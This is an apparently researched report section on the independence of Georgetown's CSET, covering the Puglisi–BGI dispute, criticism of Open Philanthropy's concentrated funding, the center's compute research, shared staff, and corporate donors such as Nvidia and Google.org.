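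Puglisi also testified that the report had met "scathing opposition" inside CSET, although it had five peer reviewers and had passed a fact check. Colleagues told her that she was not flexible in her thinking and that some of her points were a "dog-whistle." She was also asked to remove criticism of Western financial data on Chinese companies, data that other CSET researchers use. A second version of her written statement softens several claims about China and the companies but keeps all of these complaints about CSET and Georgetown.

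She found it suspicious that the internal comments resembled the arguments in the companies' letters. The resemblance could be innocent, since a careful reviewer looks for the same weak points that a hostile lawyer would attack. Murdick defended the center's reviews as difficult but essential. The comments are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were fair. But CSET did publish the report, and its findings were still strong enough for BGI to demand a retraction.

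Puglisi also said that in September 2023, when the report was nearly finished, Murdick gave her email address to a Chinese official. An embassy official then emailed her, she said, criticizing her earlier testimony in the United States and Canada and her comments to the press. She did not say that the email mentioned the unpublished report.

BGI replied to the hearing in an unsigned statement to National Review. It said Puglisi had distorted public financial information and was wrong to call the company government controlled. It compared the Chinese state's investment to American public pension funds buying shares, and said its founders and executives owned the group and its work was purely civilian and scientific. BGI did not directly address its legal threats. It also used Puglisi's testimony against her, claiming that CSET had called her report a "dog-whistle," although she had said only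 that she heard this about some of her points.

None of this is evidence of pressure from CSET's donors. Puglisi blamed an "entrenched world view" about China and what she called elite capture. The financial motives she described were those of companies seeking quick profits, academics who benefit from funding, and university leaders protecting tuition income. She did not name any CSET donor. Neither BGI nor MGI is on CSET's cumulative donor list, though the list has two anonymous entries, both below $200,000. The dispute does show how much a CSET author depends on the university, because the center can approve and publish a report, but the lawyers who would defend it in court work for Georgetown.

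Neither company had sued by late September 2024, and no later lawsuit has turned up. CSET has continued to publish research unwelcome in Beijing. In September 2025 it released a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related Chinese defense contract awards, which showed how commercial companies were helping the military adopt AI. Representative John Moolenaar, who had chaired the hearing where Puglisi testified, gave the keynote at a conference based partly on that study.

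## Does concentrated funding compromise CSET's independence?

The best-known criticism of CSET's funding appeared in Politico on October 13, 2023. Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described a network of advisers and researchers funded by Open Philanthropy. Critics told Bordelon that the network was shifting Congress's attention to the possibility that future AI could threaten human survival, and away from harms that AI already caused, such as bias and misinformation. They also feared that licenses for advanced AI, which several people in the network favored, would protect established developers from competition. Two of those developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had ties to Open Philanthropy.

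### What Politico reported

Only a few sentences of the article are about CSET. Bordelon wrote that its money came "almost entirely" from Open Philanthropy, citing the founding grant and the $42 million increase in 2021. He noted that CSET's experts had testified in Congress about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, had appeared with a RAND researcher at a Senate hearing on AI's long-term dangers. CSET also hosted fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government and think tanks.

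Most of the specific accusations concern other organizations:

| Organization | What Bordelon reported | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Its fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for senators who were preparing AI legislation. | Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program had no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. |
| RAND | It received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April and May 2023. One of its researchers said he had shared a licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff. | A spokesman said strict rules kept funders from influencing RAND's analysis. |
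| Center for a New American Security | It received several grants, including one for a researcher who later argued for licensing. | A spokeswoman said the center took no institutional positions and accepted money only for purposes that fit its mission. |
| Open Philanthropy | Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated CSET's main grants, sat on Anthropic's board. | A spokesman, Mike Levine, said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that financial gain did not motivate the funder or its grantees. |

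Tessa Baker, responding for CSET, confirmed that Open Philanthropy was still its largest donor but said the center kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. She added that some of its researchers emphasized AI's present harms, and CSET's publications support this. In July 2023, three months before the article, Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase published a framework for defining and tracking the harm that AI systems were already doing, and CSET featured it in its annual report.

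Bordelon did not report that Open Philanthropy had altered a CSET study or that CSET had campaigned for licensing, and none of the critics' quoted remarks names CSET. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, complained that the network's influence was "all kind of hidden." That description does not fit CSET's grants well, since the center puts Open Philanthropy at the top of its cumulative donor lists. It fits the fellows better, because the lists omit Horizon and don't show that Open Philanthropy also paid some people working at CSET.

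### Later criticism

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner raised a different concern, about CSET staff who had gone into government. It obtained documents showing that Jason Matheny, after leaving CSET for the White House, had hired Ben Buchanan from the center under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Buchanan later helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic at about the time the two men entered government, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions.

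The newspaper wrote that some people saw a conflict of interest in this arrangement. It also cited 2024 letters in which Senator Ted Cruz argued that borrowed experts might be shaping AI policy to benefit their organizations' funders. Cruz named Moskovitz in a letter, but the newspaper did not report that he named CSET.

The timing of CSET's chip research makes a financial motive unlikely. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) dates its first major paper on AI chips to a year before pandemic shortages made chips front-page news. The paper came out in 2020, before Anthropic existed. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary during his government work and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy did not ultimately pay for that work. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior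 White House staff.

The newspaper cautioned that these ties did not mean CSET or its donors had dictated anyone's views, because donors often support people who already agree with them. No comparable criticism of CSET's corporate donors has turned up, perhaps because companies first appeared on its donor lists in the 2024 annual report.

### Choosing whom to fund

A donor can influence policy research by funding people whose outlook it shares, even if it never comments on a draft. Open Philanthropy did this openly in 2019, when it cited Matheny's outlook as one reason for funding CSET. It remained confident in him after he left. According to Bordelon, its two 2023 grants to RAND were for Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive, to spend at his discretion.

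The staff came from a wider range of backgrounds. Besides Toner, who came from Open Philanthropy, the founding team included William Hannas, formerly a leading analyst of Chinese science at the CIA, and Jamie Baker, a former chief judge of the nation's highest military court. Levine told Politico that Open Philanthropy supported many groups that did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophic risk.

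Even so, the funder's choice affected which subjects got a large, well-staffed center. Washington gained one for AI and security in 2019, but in Bordelon's account, no donor offered anything similar to researchers on AI and civil rights. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told him that groups concerned with present harms could not match the money and organization of Open Philanthropy's network. Her complaint about unequal resources in the policy debate would stand even if every CSET report were free of interference.

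### Making renewal depend on results

Open Philanthropy could also have pressured CSET by making further funding depend on conclusions it liked. In 2019 it wrote that Matheny's departure would make it reconsider its "alignment with" CSET's plans, which suggests that it cared about agreement as well as the quality of the research. CSET called the large 2021 renewal a vote of confidence in its work and "its policy outcomes."

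Neither organization said which outcomes it meant. The phrase may have meant that officials were reading and using CSET's research, which most funders of a policy center would reward. But if it meant that the government was adopting policies Open Philanthropy favored, the renewal would have given staff a reason to keep producing research that supported those policies. No public document shows Open Philanthropy asking CSET to change a finding or threatening to withdraw funding over one.

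The lack of any known Open Philanthropy grant to CSET after 2021 doesn't show whether the funding compromised CSET's independence. A suspicious reader might link it to CSET's later research questioning an idea popular among Open Philanthropy's grantees. But CSET had always said the money would last until 2025, and a funder can have many reasons to decide that a center it launched should find other support.

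### The argument for general support

Murdick praised the 2021 funding for sparing researchers short-term deliverables, in effect arguing that general support made them freer. A donor who funds a project chooses the subject and expects a result by a certain date, so staff at a center that depends on project grants work on whatever they can get funded. Murdick told The Hoya that the center could now spend enough time on a problem "to get insights that are not easily available."

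This is a good argument about the choice of topics, but it doesn't account for a donor's power to end the center. The August 2021 renewal averaged close to $14 million a year, the annual budget that Georgetown has advertised. If Open Philanthropy had withdrawn, CSET would have had to replace nearly all of its funding or dismiss most of its staff. Ten donors who each paid a tenth of the budget might meddle more in particular projects, but none could close the center alone.

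The length of the grants reduced this danger for a while. A center with three years of funding left can risk annoying its funder, but it becomes more vulnerable as the next funding decision approaches. CSET published its best-known report challenging the prevailing view of computing power in January 2022, five months after the renewal. It kept publishing on the same theme in 2023 and early 2024, and this is better evidence of independence than the first report alone because the three-year renewal was running out.

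### Self-censorship and the reports on computing power

Researchers may avoid a subject because they expect a donor to dislike it. Outsiders can rarely detect this, because there is usually no public record of a study that nobody proposed. Anna Puglisi described internal objections in the BGI dispute, but they concerned China, and she did not attribute them to donors. The most useful public evidence is whether CSET has published conclusions that its main funder might not have wanted.

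Computing power, or "compute," is a good subject for this comparison. Advanced AI requires huge numbers of specialized chips, which governments can count and control more easily than data or ideas. Many proposals for governing AI therefore rely on compute. According to *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*, a CSET event announcement, the predominant view was that compute would be the main bottleneck on progress and so "a convenient lever for policymakers."

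Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, questioned how long compute could keep driving progress. Researchers at OpenAI had found that the compute used to train the largest models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Lohn and Musser extended that trend and worked out what it would cost:

- A model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost more than $450 million to train.
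- By June 2026, one model would cost more than the entire annual output of the U.S. economy.
- If the amount of compute a dollar could buy doubled every four years, that date would move back by only five months. Doubling every two years would delay it until May 2027.
- By the end of 2025, training one model would occupy every AI chip in every data center for three years.

The CSET report concluded that growth in compute would have to slow within a few years and that progress would depend more on better algorithms. It was right that compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, but developers have since made much better models partly by spending far more on compute. The report's value as evidence of CSET's independence doesn't depend on the forecast's accuracy.

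The recommendations did not obviously match Open Philanthropy's concerns about accidents and misuse. Lohn and Musser wanted the government to help American AI research advance by attracting more researchers, training them better, and encouraging companies to give vetted outsiders access to their largest models. They acknowledged that wider access could conflict with security.

Other CSET work reached similar conclusions. A survey of more than 400 AI researchers found that they considered talent the main resource, and CSET presented the result as a "counternarrative" to the belief that progress required ever more compute. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. In December 2024, a CSET researcher warned in the trade publication DefenseScoop that concentrating on the most advanced models could lock the United States into a costly way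 of developing AI.

Murdick drew attention to this work in his letter for the 2023 annual report, writing that CSET had brought evidence to policy discussions that "can drift toward groupthink in areas such as compute and AI governance." He did not name anyone, but the letter linked to *AI and Compute*. People at RAND and the Center for a New American Security, both Open Philanthropy grantees, had been promoting licenses for advanced AI, so the criticism probably applied to some of the funder's other grantees.

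*AI and Compute* is a weaker test of Open Philanthropy's tolerance because Lohn and Musser worked in the CyberAI project, which had its own grant from the Hewlett Foundation. They may have depended less on Open Philanthropy than most of their colleagues, though its general support paid for much of the center.

Some of CSET's other work is much closer to what Open Philanthropy wanted. Its Foundational Research Grants program has paid outside researchers to study how to make increasingly general AI systems operate as intended. CSET's *Who We Are* describes the program's subject as technical questions that may affect national security over the long term. In 2025 the center held a private workshop on using AI to automate AI research, a subject CSET said was largely missing from policy discussions.

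CSET's influential research on chips is harder to reconcile with the reasons for the founding grant. Open Philanthropy had warned against a single-minded pursuit of technological superiority. CSET wrote that its work had helped several administrations consider how to limit China's access to the equipment for making advanced chips. Such limits can serve other purposes, but one of their main aims is to preserve an American lead. In these examples, the funder's interests are easier to see in CSET's choice of subjects than in its conclusions.

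### Shared staff

Toner is the clearest personal link between CSET and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy profiled seven members of the founding team besides Matheny, and she was the only one who had worked for it. Her work there included advising policymakers and grantmakers on AI. In 2017 she recommended a $260,000 grant to Richard Danzig for a manuscript on the risks of advanced technology. The manuscript was very probably *Technology Roulette*, which Open Philanthropy later drew on in its case for CSET.

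Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy continued after she joined CSET. In late 2021, the funder's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, invited her to take his place on OpenAI's board. No record has turned up of anyone moving from CSET to Open Philanthropy's staff.

Former colleagues often share assumptions about which risks matter, and a funder may find it easier to trust a center run by people it knows. Both can happen without instructions from the donor. But tracing a particular conclusion to a shared background is difficult, as one of Toner's publications shows. In October 2023, she and two co-authors published a CSET report that criticized OpenAI over safety and ethics issues around the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly complained that the report praised Anthropic's approach to safety while faulting his company's.

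A critic could point out that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and a defender could answer that Toner criticized OpenAI while sitting on its board. Neither fact shows why the authors reached their conclusions.

### Company money and chip export controls

Foundation money and company money overlap in CSET's case because Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. He told Politico in 2023 that any return on the investment would go to philanthropy. The Washington Examiner reported that he transferred the stake, then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025. The transfer ended his personal interest in the shares, but if the charity has kept them, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

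Nvidia has a more direct interest in CSET's research because it sells AI chips, and American export controls limit what it can sell to China. It first appeared as a donor in 2025, the same year as the study of Chinese defense contracts, which CSET said had informed congressional oversight of advanced chip exports. A CSET analyst told CNBC that China's chip industry still lagged well behind because of controls on manufacturing equipment.

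That September, a newsletter from CSET (2025) covered Representative John Moolenaar's proposal to allow China to buy only chips slightly better than those it could make itself. According to the newsletter, this would probably block sales of Nvidia's B30A.

None of this looks like research written to please Nvidia. The company's gift was also too small to give it much power over CSET, at most about 0.1% of the center's advertised annual budget. A small gift may still help a company get researchers' attention, but there is no evidence that this one changed what they wrote.

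Google.org is a harder case. Its gift in 2025 was at least $1 million, or 7% of the same budget, and the donor list doesn't include its purpose. CSET held a workshop with Google DeepMind on the risks of the most advanced AI systems in July 2023, before Google.org became a donor. CSET now plans to expand its research on the security and governance of such systems, which Google develops. Because Open Philanthropy isn't on the 2025 list, losing a donor of this size would hurt CSET more than it would have in 2021.

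CSET has also published arguments that AI companies might not welcome. In 2025, three of its researchers argued in The Hill against a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, which would have spared developers a range of local rules. There is no comparable example of a report on Google, so the effect of Google's money is still largely untested.

Disclosure is weak in the documents where it can be checked. The acknowledgments in *AI and Compute* thank five people, including Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, without giving their employers. They also name no donor, although Hewlett was funding the authors' project and Open Philanthropy was supporting the center. The *2025 Annual Report* describes CSET's contribution to oversight of chip exports and lists Nvidia as a donor four pages later, with no note connecting the two. CSET's published rules don't require such a note.
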